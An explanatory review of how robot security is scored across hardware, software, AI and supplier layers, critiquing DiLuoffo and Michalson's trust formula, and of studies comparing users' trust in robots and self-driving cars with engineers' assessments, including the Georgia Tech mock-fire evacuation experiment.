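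DiLuoffo and Michalson searched the literature for a security-based score that covers a whole robot. The score has to cover every part because an attacker needs only one way in, and well-protected software is little use if somebody has tampered with the chip that runs it. They found that each source dealt with only part of a robot and that the metrics did not consistently include the relevant costs. They therefore picked a metric for each of five layers and proposed a way to combine them. DiLuoffo's 2021 doctoral dissertation, *Internal Cognitive Assurance Model for Autonomous Robotic Systems (ICAMARS)*, describes the same scheme in more detail.

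### Five layers

| Layer | What an assessor examines | Proposed score |
|---|---|---|
| System | The robot as a whole | Common Criteria level |
| Hardware | Chips and circuit boards | Design integrity |
| Software | Operating system, drivers and applications | Severity of vulnerabilities |
| AI | Networks that recognise objects or steer | Distance from a certified region |
| Suppliers | Companies that make the parts | Supplier scorecard |

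**System.** Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The manufacturer states what the product protects and against which threats, and an independent laboratory checks these claims. The evaluation assurance levels run from EAL1, which mainly involves testing, to EAL7, which requires a mathematically verified design. DiLuoffo uses the first five levels. An EAL2 evaluation takes four to six months and costs up to $170,000, while an EAL5 evaluation takes two to four years and costs up to $2 million.

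The level indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checked the manufacturer's claims, and those claims can be narrow. If the maker of the delivery robot had only the drawer lock evaluated, an EAL4 certificate would be no evidence about the robot's wireless link.

**Hardware.** Someone could add a hidden circuit to a chip while it is being designed or made. Kimura's design integrity score measures how closely a chip matches its intended design in five ways, including logic, structure and power use. The assessor multiplies the result by the quality of the reference design. If a chip scores 0.9 for integrity but half the design documents are missing, its trust score might be 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The reduction makes sense because nobody can check a chip against a design they don't have. It also means a robot maker who buys ordinary chips, without their design files, can't score well.

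**Software.** Security researchers grade vulnerabilities by severity, most often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. These grades cover only known vulnerabilities, so software that nobody has examined can look flawless. DiLuoffo instead uses part of a related system that covers weaknesses in general. That part rates what an attacker could achieve, from 0 for no impact to 1 if the robot could no longer do its tasks.

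**AI.** A small change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. For some networks, software can calculate a region around an image in which no change will alter the network's classification. The AI score depends on distance from this certified region.

**Suppliers.** The supplier score uses the categories from a scorecard by the defence company Northrop Grumman, together with a grading scale on which 50 or less is unsatisfactory and more than 90 is excellent. A scorecard describes a company, so it is only indirect evidence about a particular part. It can also reflect assumptions about nationality. In one of DiLuoffo's examples, an Intel processor gets a higher trust level than one based on RISC-V, an open-source chip design, partly because Intel is American and the other manufacturer is overseas.

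*Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026) recommends judging robots by properties that buyers can test instead of by country of origin. These include a machine-readable list of every chip and software component, signed updates, and attestation, in which the hardware proves cryptographically what it is and what it is running. A hospital could then check a robot the same way wherever it was made.

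### A formula in which danger raises trust

The 2021 version of DiLuoffo and Michalson's survey (a journal version followed in 2023) proposes this formula:

TM = LV × AER × AED × ATA

TM is the trust metric and LV is the level value, the layer's own grade. AER is the reward an adversary could gain from an exploit, AED is the damage the exploit could do, and ATA is the likelihood that the adversary acts. Each runs from 0 to 1.

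Suppose the delivery robot's software has a level value of 0.8, the reward and the damage are both 0.5, and the likelihood of an attack is 0.2. The trust metric is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.04. If a criminal gang starts targeting hospital robots and the likelihood rises to 0.9, the metric becomes 0.18. The trust score is now four and a half times as high, even though the robot hasn't changed and the danger has grown. A larger reward or more serious damage would also raise the score.

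The obvious repair is to replace the three threat factors with their complements, so that an attack likelihood of 0.2 enters the formula as 0.8. Another option is to borrow the usual approach from risk assessment:

trust = 1 − (likelihood of an attack × chance that it succeeds × damage)

This version leaves out the reward, which matters mainly because it makes an attack more likely. If a level value of 0.8 meant that 20% of attacks succeed, the three formulas would give these scores:

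| Likelihood of attack | As printed | With complements | Risk formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

Both alternatives move in the right direction, but with the complements, a robot that is certain to be attacked would always score 0, even if its defences were perfect. The risk formula avoids this, but it requires the share of attacks a robot will withstand. Nobody has that number, since an EAL4 certificate doesn't provide it.

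The dissertation also makes it hard to believe that DiLuoffo and Michalson meant to use the complements. It fixes the likelihood of an attack at 1, assuming that an adversary will always try. With complements, this would make every score 0. In the table for each layer, it also pairs the highest trust level with the highest damage and the highest reward.

A more charitable reading is that the score measures how much protection a robot needs. The score should then rise with the threat, because a robot that carries controlled drugs is a more attractive target than one that carries linen and should have stronger protection. DiLuoffo comes close to this idea when he describes a robot that faces high damage and high reward and therefore needs high assurance at every layer. But on this reading the level value doesn't belong in the product, because it describes the protection a robot already has.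 A buyer needs to compare the protection a robot needs with the protection it has, and multiplying them hides the difference.

For software, the level value also raises the score when it should lower it, because a high technical impact means that an attacker could do more. With DiLuoffo's numbers, software with high-impact weaknesses gets 0.9 × 1.75 × 1, or 1.58, before rescaling, while software with low-impact weaknesses gets 0.3 × 1.25 × 0.6, or 0.23. The more dangerous software therefore scores seven times as high on the dissertation's software trust metric. Complementing only the three threat factors would not correct this.

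### Multiplying grades

"EAL4", "marginal" and "low-medium" are ordinal grades, which have an order but no defined distance between them. To multiply them, someone has to assign each grade a number, and that choice can decide whether a robot with a high grade for hardware and a low one for software scores higher than a robot with a medium grade for both.

| Numbers for low, medium and high | Robot A | Robot B |
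|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Both sets of numbers respect the order of the grades, so the grades themselves provide no reason to prefer one winner to the other.

DiLuoffo's numbers come partly from published scoring systems and partly from adjustments to them. The scale for the attacker's reward originally had three values, 0.8, 1 and 1.2. DiLuoffo added 0.4 and 0.6 to give it five, like the other scales. The damage scale runs from 1 to 2. Neither set of values is a probability, although both are labelled as probabilities in the general formula. Their products can exceed 1, so the scores need rescaling.

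This rescaling has a large effect on the system score. DiLuoffo multiplies the Common Criteria level by the cost of the evaluation, the months it takes, the damage and the reward. However, the program gives all five levels the same value, 0.2, so the level affects the score only through the cost, time, damage and reward assigned to it. Cost and time have the most influence. If laboratories doubled their prices for an EAL4 evaluation, the raw trust score for EAL4 would also double.

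The following table applies DiLuoffo's upper estimates. The raw scores are relative to EAL5.

| Level | Cost | Months | Damage × reward | Raw score | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | $0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 to 0.40 |
| EAL2 | $170,000 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.003 | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| EAL3 | $225,000 | 9 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| EAL4 | $750,000 | 24 | 1.75 | 0.14 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| EAL5 | $2,000,000 | 48 | 2.40 | 1 | 0.90 to 1 |

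DiLuoffo turns the raw scores into final ranges by fitting a curve and rescaling the results again. This raises an EAL4 robot from about a seventh of the top score to more than three quarters of it, with no change in the robot or its evaluation. In the hardware layer, by contrast, the final ranges are exactly the same as those for design integrity alone, so multiplying by damage and reward made no difference.

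### Safety levels beside security levels

DiLuoffo also includes a table comparing Common Criteria levels with grades from safety standards. For example, it places SIL 2 beside EAL3, and both SIL 4 and ASIL D beside EAL5. All these schemes require more rigorous work at higher levels, so the table is a reasonable rough guide to effort.

Converting between safety levels and Common Criteria levels is misleading, because safety levels concern dangerous malfunctions, while Common Criteria levels concern how carefully a laboratory has checked protection against attackers. A delivery robot's stop function could meet SIL 2 even if the robot has a maintenance password that anyone can guess. Its login system could have an EAL3 certificate even if its laser scanner often fails.

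Protection against attackers can also interfere with other goals. In DiLuoffo's design, a robot that detects physical tampering may delete its own encryption keys, which would protect patients' data but leave the robot with limited capabilities and could keep a patient waiting for medicine. DiLuoffo also found that running ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, with full security raised the average message delay from 260 to 1,363 microseconds and cut the number of messages per second by 80%. The extra millisecond hardly matters for a slow delivery robot, but it could for a machine that has to react quickly or process a lot of sensor data.

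### What the AI scores measure

For the AI layer, DiLuoffo recommends two tools, CLEVER and CNN-Cert. Both concern adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The aim is to find a distance within which no alteration can change the answer. In simplified form:

safe distance = lead of the winning answer ÷ fastest rate at which the lead can shrink

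Suppose the delivery robot's network scores an image 5 for "person" and 3 for "wall", a lead of 2. If the lead can shrink by at most 4 for each unit of change to the image, no change smaller than 0.5 units can switch the network's answer from "person" to "wall".

CNN-Cert calculates a guaranteed safe distance for convolutional networks, a common type of image network. CLEVER estimates the fastest rate of change of the network's output by sampling random points near the image. This is practical for larger networks, but the sample may miss the point where the output changes fastest. If the true rate is 4 and the estimate is 1, the safe distance would come out as 2 instead of 0.5, four times too large.

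*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER and compared its estimates with the smallest changes that two kinds of attack needed to succeed. For two of the networks, the estimate was smaller than the change needed in more than 96% of examples. In the rest, an attack succeeded within the distance estimated to be safe. A stronger attack might have found more such cases.

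Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, described how the estimate could be far too high. If a robot's software rounds the brightness of each pixel before the network receives it, a minute change usually has no effect. CLEVER then finds a rate of 0 at almost every point it samples and rates the network as extremely robust. But a slightly larger change still gets past the rounding and fools the network as easily as before, and CLEVER gives no warning that its estimate is wrong.

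*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a reply by CLEVER's developers, notes that the method samples many points and uses the network's raw scores, which avoids some of the numerical problems. It also extends the method to networks with steps such as rounding. This deals with Goodfellow's example, but the result is still an estimate, and a manufacturer that wants to claim a minimum level of robustness needs a guaranteed bound.

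Even a guaranteed bound doesn't measure how well a network *detects* attacks, although DiLuoffo's dissertation describes the distance that way. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that a certificate specifies only the distance to the nearest image that would get a different answer. It can't distinguish an altered image from a clean one, because both can receive certificates. An attacker who can see the certificates may even use them to search for attacks more efficiently. Most certificates also cover only small changes to pixel values, and are unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted image.

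Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, add that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. If the delivery robot's network confidently mistakes a patient in a white gown for the wall, a large certified distance means only that the network will keep making this mistake when the image changes slightly. They recommend reporting the share of test images for which the network's answer is both correct and certified at a stated distance.

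That share can be low. The method in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reached only 5.4% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a distance of 2. Doubling the random noise used for certification raised the share to 24.8%, which still left about three quarters of the images without a correct, certified answer. A distance of 2 is also small. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it would change each colour value by about 0.5% of its range.

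Researchers usually test these methods on standard image collections. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, uses handwritten digits and two sets of small photographs. It reports the share of images that a verifier can certify and the share that withstand a strong set of attacks. The share of images on which the model is actually robust lies between the two, so a robot's buyer would learn more from both figures than from either alone. The buyer would also need both figures for images from the robot's workplace, such as a hospital corridor.

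The computation needed to calculate a certificate has fallen sharply since 2021. For common types of network, checking exactly whether any harmful change exists can take impractically long as the network grows. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to have a known limit on their sensitivity, so they produce a certificate each time they process an image. A robot could therefore get a certificate for every camera frame and slow down when the certified distance is small, although it would get no warning about a confident mistake.

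DiLuoffo's own AI grades come from made-up distances, not measurements of any network. The program runs through the same set of distances five times, each time multiplying them by a different pair of values for damage and reward. The highest results are 2.4, 1.75, 1.2, 0.75 and 0.4, which are the products of those pairs. After rescaling, they become 1, 0.73, 0.50, 0.31 and 0.17. The top three grades below "high" start at 0.72, 0.50 and 0.31, so these boundaries reflect what an attacker could gain and destroy rather than how hard the AI is to fool.

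### Joining the layers in a Bayesian network

DiLuoffo combines the layers with a Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities through tables of probabilities, as the OPTIMo model of a user's trust does. The quantities in DiLuoffo's network are features of the robot, such as the quality of a supplier or whether the robot checks its firmware (its basic startup software) before running it.

In an invented example with only two quantities, an assessor thinks there is a 70% chance that a supplier is good. Good suppliers deliver secure firmware 90% of the time and poor ones 60% of the time, so the chance that the firmware is secure is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 81%. If a test then shows that the firmware is insecure, the chance that the supplier is good falls from 70% to 37%, and the assessor has reason to recheck the supplier's other parts.

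A Bayesian network can work with incomplete information and reason in both directions, which a simple product of grades can't do. In DiLuoffo's version, the firmware passes an assurance score to the operating system, which passes its own score to the AI, and so on. Each layer also has a reputation that drops when errors occur. The robot could use the result to decide whether it is secure enough to accept a request, such as one involving confidential data.

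The results are only as accurate as the probabilities in the tables. If the assessor in the example believed that poor suppliers deliver secure firmware 30% of the time rather than 60%, the chance of secure firmware would be 72% instead of 81%. DiLuoffo takes values from standards and other industry sources, but a standard that defines a grade doesn't give the probability that a robot with that grade is secure. The dissertation describes a more careful approach by Henshel and colleagues, who consulted 30 cybersecurity researchers over a year and used data from attacks on a test network.

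DiLuoffo ran the network for an imaginary version of the Knightscope K5, a security patrol robot, with added protection and top-rated suppliers. With seven features set, including encrypted firmware and protection against tampering, the probability of high firmware assurance was about 82%. A sensitivity analysis with the same settings gave values from 0.001% to 93%, with an average of 83%. DiLuoffo had built the tables so that protective features lead to high assurance, so the high average is not independent evidence that such a robot would be hard to break into.

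DiLuoffo attacked real robot software but didn't use the attacks to test the trust score. In one set of attacks, an altered encryption library exposed the keys that protect messages in ROS 2. To test the score, researchers could score several real robots, hire security testers who don't know the scores, and record how long they need to take control of each robot. If the testers took control of high-scoring robots as quickly as low-scoring ones, the scores would be of little use to a buyer.

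### Trust, resilience and agility

DiLuoffo and Michalson also describe a framework by Jin-Hee Cho and colleagues that divides a system's trustworthiness into trust, resilience and agility. Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from disruption, and agility is the ability to adapt quickly to change. A later version adds security as a fourth part. Each part has narrower attributes, and assessors gather evidence about them from risk assessments, vulnerability searches and simulated attacks.

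Cho's framework covers what happens after an attack succeeds, which the product of threat factors omits. Suppose attackers disable one hospital's robots once in two years, and the robots are out of use for three weeks. Attackers disable another hospital's robots three times in the same period, but staff restore them within an hour each time. The second hospital has weaker defences but loses at most three hours of service, compared with 504 at the first. Which outcome is preferable depends on what the attackers can do before the robots are restored, since an hour is long enough to steal drugs or patients' data.

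The framework works better as a checklist than as a formula, because many of its branches are hard to measure. *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* (Kott and Linkov, 2021) says that researchers are not very good at measuring security rigorously and are even worse at measuring resilience. Attributes can also overlap, so a robot gets credit twice if an assessor counts fast software updates under both resilience and agility.

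The meaning of "trust" has changed as others have adopted the framework. Cho and colleagues use the word for an attribute of a computer system. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) applies the same four parts to teams of people and machines, but defines team trust as people's confidence in autonomous systems and their willingness to interact with them. Under this definition, a team could raise its trustworthiness score by becoming more confident in a robot that has not improved, which would be overtrust.

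### Composite scores since 2025

Recent composite scores are simpler than DiLuoffo's. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) rates four-legged robots on encryption, authentication (how the robot checks who is giving it commands), firmware, past vulnerabilities and the supply chain. It weights all five equally in its composite, then recalculates the scores with three sets of weights, since a buyer who worries about safety may care most about authentication and firmware. This is good practice because it lets buyers see whether a robot's rank depends on priorities as well as on evidence.

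The scores also depend on how much manufacturers publish. When sources conflict, the survey uses the lower rating. Two robots with little public documentation, ANYmal and the DEEP Robotics X30, received cautious ratings that may not reflect how secure they are. Low scores for secrecy give manufacturers a reason to publish more. But a low score can then mean either that a robot has weak encryption or that nobody outside the company knows what encryption it has, and these call for different responses from a buyer.

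A long record of known vulnerabilities is also ambiguous, because the robot may be badly made or popular with researchers who look for flaws and report them.

*Chain-of-Trust* (2025) uses a large language model to evaluate devices, including robots, as potential partners for a task such as 3D mapping. It evaluates them in stages instead of adding or multiplying scores. Only devices that pass one stage go on to the next, so a fast connection can't make up for poor data protection. In the paper's example, robots get a low grade for computing security because they run the open-source Robot Operating System. This rule is crude because it gives a carefully secured robot the same grade as one with every protection switched off.

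A weighted sum has the opposite weakness from a product, because high scores on some parts can make up for a dangerously low score on another. *AgentAudit* (2026), which evaluates AI agents rather than robots, caps the total to prevent this. It combines ten scores, each out of 100, and gives security a weight of 0.08. An agent that scores 20 on security and 90 on everything else has a weighted sum of 84.4. But the total can't exceed 30 when security or either of two other critical scores is 29.9 or below, so this agent gets 30.

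The cap prevents a high total from hiding a critical failure, but it also makes the total jump suddenly at the threshold. With the other scores at 90, an agent with a security score of 30 gets a total of 85.2, while one with 29.9 gets 30. Few security tests are precise enough to justify such a difference. *AgentAudit* also reports all ten component scores and a confidence value for each, so readers can see how close the agent was to the threshold.

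Composite scores also go out of date. A robot that was secure when the hospital bought it may become vulnerable when someone publishes a flaw in its operating system. *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications* (2024) suggests using two values, a fixed one for comparing systems and one that changes over time for everyday decisions. The hospital could use the fixed value to choose a robot and the changing one to decide whether to keep it running until the manufacturer repairs the flaw.

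## Where users' trust and engineers' assessments differ

To find out whether its nurses trust its delivery robots too much, a hospital has to compare how much the nurses trust the robots with how often the robots fail. Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, made such a comparison for a small self-driving car.

### Three engineers and 62 users

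The car was a modified Renault Twizy that a Dutch research programme was developing to carry people and goods around a university campus. Three engineers who worked on its controls, route planning and safety looked at bird's-eye pictures of nine situations on city roads, imagined the finished car in each one, and rated how reliably it would behave. Ratings ran from 1, meaning the car could not handle the situation safely and should ideally never encounter it, to 5, meaning it would handle the situation perfectly.

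The 62 users were students and staff at the University of Twente, none of whom had used an automated vehicle before. They sat in a simulator while the car drove itself towards each situation. Before the car had to react, an experimenter paused the drive, read out the same description the engineers had seen, and asked the user to rate from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the car could handle the situation.

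| Situation | Users' median | Engineers' median | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a stationary bus | 3 | 4 | Lower |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | 3 | 4 | Lower |
| Road completely closed | 3 | 4 | Lower |
| Truck with right of way at a junction | 4 | 3 | Higher |
| Oncoming traffic on a blind uphill curve | 5 | 4 | Higher |
| Traffic cones in the lane | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |
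| Curve between parked cars | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |
| Car partly blocking the lane | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |
| Busy roundabout | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |

Walker and colleagues describe the three lower ratings as undertrust and the two higher ones as overtrust. People's explanations suggest why users and engineers differed. At the junction, 61% of users expected the car to behave safely, mostly because they had faith in its sensors or because the truck was easy to see. The engineers worried whether the software would detect the truck and obey the right-of-way rule. Software can miss an object that is obvious to a person. At the closed road, many users couldn't tell what the car would do after it stopped, since it would have to turn round and find another route.

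The engineers were giving opinions about their own work, an unfinished car whose reliability nobody knew. They saw each situation from above, while the users saw it from the driver's seat, where a bus can hide the road ahead. The users who gave the bus situation a lower rating may therefore have been right, in which case "undertrust" is the wrong word for their response.

A median of three ratings can also hide a serious disagreement. For the roundabout, the published median and standard deviation fit only the ratings 1, 4 and 5. One engineer thought the car should never enter that roundabout, and another thought it would cope perfectly. The users' median was also 4, so the analysis counts their trust as well calibrated. The statistical test treated the engineers' median as a known value, even though three other engineers might have answered differently.

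The four non-significant differences don't prove that the two groups agree. Walker and colleagues planned the study to detect medium-sized differences, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. To show agreement, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they are willing to ignore, such as half a point, and then show that the real difference is smaller.

Users also filled in a version of the Jian scale before and after the session, and their average trust in automated vehicles rose from 4.13 to 4.36 out of 7. They had seen the car drive up to the nine situations but never deal with any of them. Their trust apparently grew because of uneventful driving, which gave them no evidence of how the car would handle the difficult parts.

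### Subtracting capability from trust

The simplest score for calibration is a difference:

calibration gap = trust − capability

A positive gap means overtrust and a negative gap means undertrust. The subtraction makes sense only if both numbers have the same unit. For example, a hospital could ask a nurse how many of the next 100 samples she expects the robot to deliver on time. If she says 95 and the robot delivers 90 on time, the gap is +5. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend asking people to estimate quantities such as a robot's success rate or sensing range, and comparing their estimates with measured values.

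They also recommend reporting overestimates and underestimates separately, because an average can hide both. If the correct answer is 90 and two nurses say 100 and 80, their average is right even though each is wrong by 10.

A gap can also be zero on average for someone who has learned nothing about the robot. Researchers can detect this by measuring how sensitive trust is to changes in capability, which Lee and See call resolution:

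sensitivity = change in trust ÷ change in capability

Suppose a software update raises the robot's success rate from 60% to 90%, and two nurses estimate the rate before and after.

| | Robot's success rate | Nurse A's estimate | Nurse B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| After the update | 90% | 75% | 95% |

Nurse A overestimates by 15 points and then underestimates by 15, so her average gap is 0. Her sensitivity is also 0. Nurse B always overestimates by 5 points, but her sensitivity is 1, so her estimates would be much more useful for deciding when to send an urgent sample by robot.

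*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a game designed to measure trust, reliance and capability together. A player and an automated helper called Otto sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt. Otto can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time, depending on the round. Players choose Otto's share of the work, and the game pauses every 20 pieces so they can report how much they trust Otto. The paper has no results yet.

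Comparing reliance with capability needs care because the best level of reliance often differs from the robot's success rate. Suppose a robot succeeds at 80% of jobs and a person at 60%. If the person gives the robot 80% of the jobs and does the rest, 76% of the jobs succeed. If the person gives it every job, 80% succeed, so complete reliance on an imperfect robot can be sensible when the alternative is worse.

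A user who knows a robot's exact success rate can still overtrust it. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, cites a definition of overtrust as misunderstanding a risk, by underestimating either the chance of a mistake or the loss it would cause. For example, a nurse may know that a robot loses one sample in 100 but assume that the patient will only need another blood test. If the lost sample is a biopsy that surgeons can't easily repeat, she trusts the robot too much because she has underestimated the loss, even though she knows the failure rate.

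### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers can avoid the problem of units by looking at individual decisions. They count how often someone accepts a robot's mistakes and how often they reject its correct actions:

over-reliance = wrong actions accepted ÷ all wrong actions

under-reliance = correct actions overridden ÷ all correct actions

Suppose a robot acts 100 times and is correct 90 times. Its operator, who can override any action, overrides nine of the correct ones and four of the wrong ones.

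| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct actions | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Wrong actions | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The user accepts six of the robot's ten errors and rejects nine of its 90 correct actions, so her over-reliance is 60% and her under-reliance is 10%. A manager who compared only her 87% acceptance rate with the robot's 90% reliability would wrongly conclude that her reliance was well calibrated.

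Two other operators could have the same acceptance rate but very different results. One might override all 10 errors and 3 correct actions, while the other might override 13 correct actions and miss every error. If the errors are dangerous, the hospital would want to hire the first operator and retrain the second.

The operator in the table does better than chance, since overriding 13 actions at random would catch only 1.3 errors on average. Whether she improves the overall result depends on how well she does the job herself. The robot alone gets 90 actions right. With her supervision, the total is 81 plus however many of the 13 overridden actions she completes correctly. She therefore has to get at least ten of the 13 right to improve on the robot alone, assuming that all errors are equally serious. If one of the errors she catches would have injured somebody, her supervision could be worthwhile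 even if she loses a few samples.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies of people who received advice from AI. Of these, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. These measures have the same weakness as compliance rates, because someone who accepts bad advice might have made the same mistake without it.

Ten of the studies therefore use a newer pair of measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. People decide both before and after they see the advice, and the measures include only cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right:

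relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = correct decisions kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

For example, a nurse chooses a route and then sees the robot's recommendation. She switches to the robot's route in 15 of the 20 cases where she is wrong and the robot is right, a rate of 0.75. She keeps her own choice in only two of the five cases where she is right and the robot is wrong, a rate of 0.40. She benefits from the robot's good advice but follows its bad advice too often.

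These measures work for recommendations, but they are hard to apply to a robot that is already moving, because nobody can ask a nurse which way it should swerve before it does. Most of the evidence behind them also comes from people with no expertise in the task or AI, who took part in 20 of the 22 studies. Seven of the studies used simulated AI.

### The mock fire

In probably the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots, people in a staged emergency had to decide whether to follow a robot that might be leading them the wrong way. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 participants followed it, including the half who had watched the same robot perform badly a few minutes earlier.

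Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment in which volunteers, mostly college students, followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. The volunteers did not know what the experiment was about, and a hidden researcher steered the robot. In the version with mistakes, the robot first led people into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

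While participants completed a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red. It pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs.

The figure of 26 out of 26 omits four of the 30 people who took part, according to the technology blog Ubergizmo (2016). The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and the other two stayed in the room. If those two count as not following the robot, the result is 26 out of 28, or 93%, which is still high.

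The team also tried more obvious failures with a few more people. In one version, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but people still followed it during the emergency. In another, it pointed towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Most participants did not leave the way they had entered, but Georgia Tech reports only that some headed for the dark room. Georgia Tech gives a total of 42 volunteers, so if 30 were in the main experiment, only 12 were left for all the other versions.

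The people in the main experiment may not have trusted the robot too much. The robot had got lost on the way to a conference room, but people could reasonably have assumed that a machine labelled as an emergency guide would know where the exits were. The smoke also gave them a reason to avoid the hallway. The researchers hadn't measured how often the robot led people to safe exits, so they couldn't calculate a gap between trust and capability. People's responses to the dark room are better evidence of overtrust, although few people saw it.

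Robinette and colleagues suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure because people had little time to think. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered. Participants may have realised they weren't in danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Students may also trust technology more than other people do. Some of these explanations have little to do with trust in the robot, and the experiment couldn't separate them.

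### Attempts to repeat and explain the result

In on-screen simulations, people have been much less willing to follow a robot. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes a virtual emergency in which a robot offered to take people to an exit on the right. In some versions the robot had made mistakes earlier, and in some, a crowd ran to the left. The robot either led people all the way or pointed them towards the next robot.

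| | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed a robot that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

In the simulation, the share of people who followed a leading robot fell by 15 percentage points if the robot had made a mistake, and by 30 if there was a crowd. Participants in the mock fire had no crowd to follow, but this can't fully explain the difference, since 40% of people in the simulation ignored a faulty robot even when there was no crowd. Real smoke, a physical robot and the presence of researchers in the building may have made people more compliant.

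In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tested whether a robot could regain people's trust with a short message in the hardest case, when it had made an earlier mistake and a crowd was running the other way.

| What the robot's message contained | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| A request to follow | 22% |
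| A request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| A request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| A request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Each group had about 60 people. The difference between no message and "because I am a robot" could be chance, but the last two messages clearly raised the share who followed. The last message gave people little reason to follow, because the two exits were the same distance away. The robot was equally capable in every group, so an engineer would assess it identically in all five rows, while a measure of users' trust would almost quadruple.

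People's reports also differed from their behavior. Across the four groups that received a message, 47% said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only about 31% followed it, according to records of their movements. Some people may have started to follow it and then changed their minds, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

It is still unclear how well simulation results apply to real buildings. Wagner reports that physical experiments to check earlier simulations had "mixed results". Virtual reality may be more realistic than a computer screen because it surrounds people with the scene. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a virtual reality version of an earlier physical study, in which a robot guided people to a distant, unfamiliar exit although familiar ones were nearby. People's choice of exit,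 evacuation time and trust were close to those in the physical version. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) filmed 14 people in a physical evacuation, mainly to build models that predict how evacuees move.

Across these experiments, the share of people who followed a robot in an emergency ranged from 2% to over 90%, depending on the setting, the presence of other people and how the robot gave directions. The results don't support a general claim that people blindly follow robots in emergencies, and the wide range makes it hard to predict from one experiment how people will behave around a particular robot.

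### Why the two sides diverge

*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can calculate trust directly from a robot's trustworthiness, or trustworthiness from trust, because trust also depends on the person and the situation. Nurses and engineers can reach different conclusions about the same robot even when both are careful and honest.

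Some disagreements come only from the units. A nurse's trust score of 5.25 out of 7 cannot be compared with a mean time between failures of 4,000 hours. Even in Walker and colleagues' study, where both groups used a scale from 1 to 5, an engineer's 4 may have meant something different from a student's 4.

Engineers also work with averages, while each user sees only a few runs. Suppose a hospital's robots lose one sample in 100, and each nurse sends 20 samples. About 82% of the nurses will never see a loss. The other 18% will see at least one, so in their experience the robots fail at least 5% of the time. Nurses in both groups can report what they saw accurately and still disagree about how reliable the robots are.

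More experience should bring people's estimates closer to the engineers' figure, but only if they keep using the robot and the robot stays the same. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that someone who expects little from a robot may avoid it and so never discover what it can do. People may also become more confident because nothing has gone wrong yet, even as the robot's parts wear out. Pagliarani and colleagues consider this kind of overtrust the most important case, and a single-session study can't detect it.

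Users and engineers can also disagree about what a failure is. Walker and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a system performs as its designers expect, but users may expect something else. When the researchers asked users which behaviour had not met their expectations, half of the 38 answers were about steering. The car kept making small corrections to stay in the middle of its lane, as its designers intended. Another 18% were complaints that the car drove too fast, although it never exceeded the speed limit.

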